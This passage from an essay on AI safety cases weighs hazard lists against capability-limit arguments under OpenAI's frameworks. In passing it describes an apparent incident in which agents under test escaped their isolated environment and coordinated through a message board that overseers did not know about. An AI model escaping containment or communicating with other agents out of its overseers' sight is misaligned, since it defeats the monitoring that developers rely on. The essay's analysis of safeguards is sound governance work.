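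Two later statements from OpenAI are broader. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out layers of protection from research through to public release. On 30 November the company called on all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems well enough. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that OpenAI would rather give up building superhuman AI than risk losing control of it. Under this proposal, capability thresholds would still determine when a developer has to act, and a probabilistic target would be one way to specify how much proof is required.

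### Whether a safety case needs a list

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Companies in dangerous industries have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The argument begins with a main claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

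A developer can divide the claim by hazard, listing the ways the run could harm outsiders and showing that a safeguard controls each one. The main claim then follows only if the list omits nothing important, so the developer also has to argue that the list is complete. Similarly, under OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Safeguards Report that identifies the ways a severe harm could come about, matches each with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If nobody had thought of agents recruiting one another, such a report would have contained no safeguard against it and would still have looked complete.

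The developer can instead argue that the system is limited in what it can do. The framework suggests claiming either that the model cannot carry out tasks by itself or that it has no access to anything through which it could do harm. If either claim is true, it rules out unlisted misbehaviour as well as listed, much as a reactor's containment building protects against accidents nobody listed. The developer still needs to list the connections between the system and the outside world, but that list is shorter than a list of everything an agent might try.

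The evidence for the limit is the weak point. OpenAI had tested the isolation of the environment it used in July, and the isolation still failed. A safety case written the day before the model's tests began could have cited the isolation results in good faith. A claim that the model was too weak to escape would have been no better supported, since the model's tests were meant to find out how strong it was.

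A safety case could also have helped by recording the argument's assumptions, because a broken assumption is often easier to notice than an unlisted danger. The *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires staff to note the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If a safety case for the July tests had included the line "valid only while agents cannot communicate with one another", the observations in late May would have contradicted it, and OpenAI would have had a reason to stop without knowing what the agents might do next.

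But somebody would have had to think of writing that line, and the people who saw the messages would have had to know that it mattered. When OpenAI's security staff dealt with an earlier disruption on 5 July, their leaders did not know that the agents had been using a message board. A safety case shortens the list by replacing possible failures with assumptions, but it can still omit the assumption that turns out to be false.
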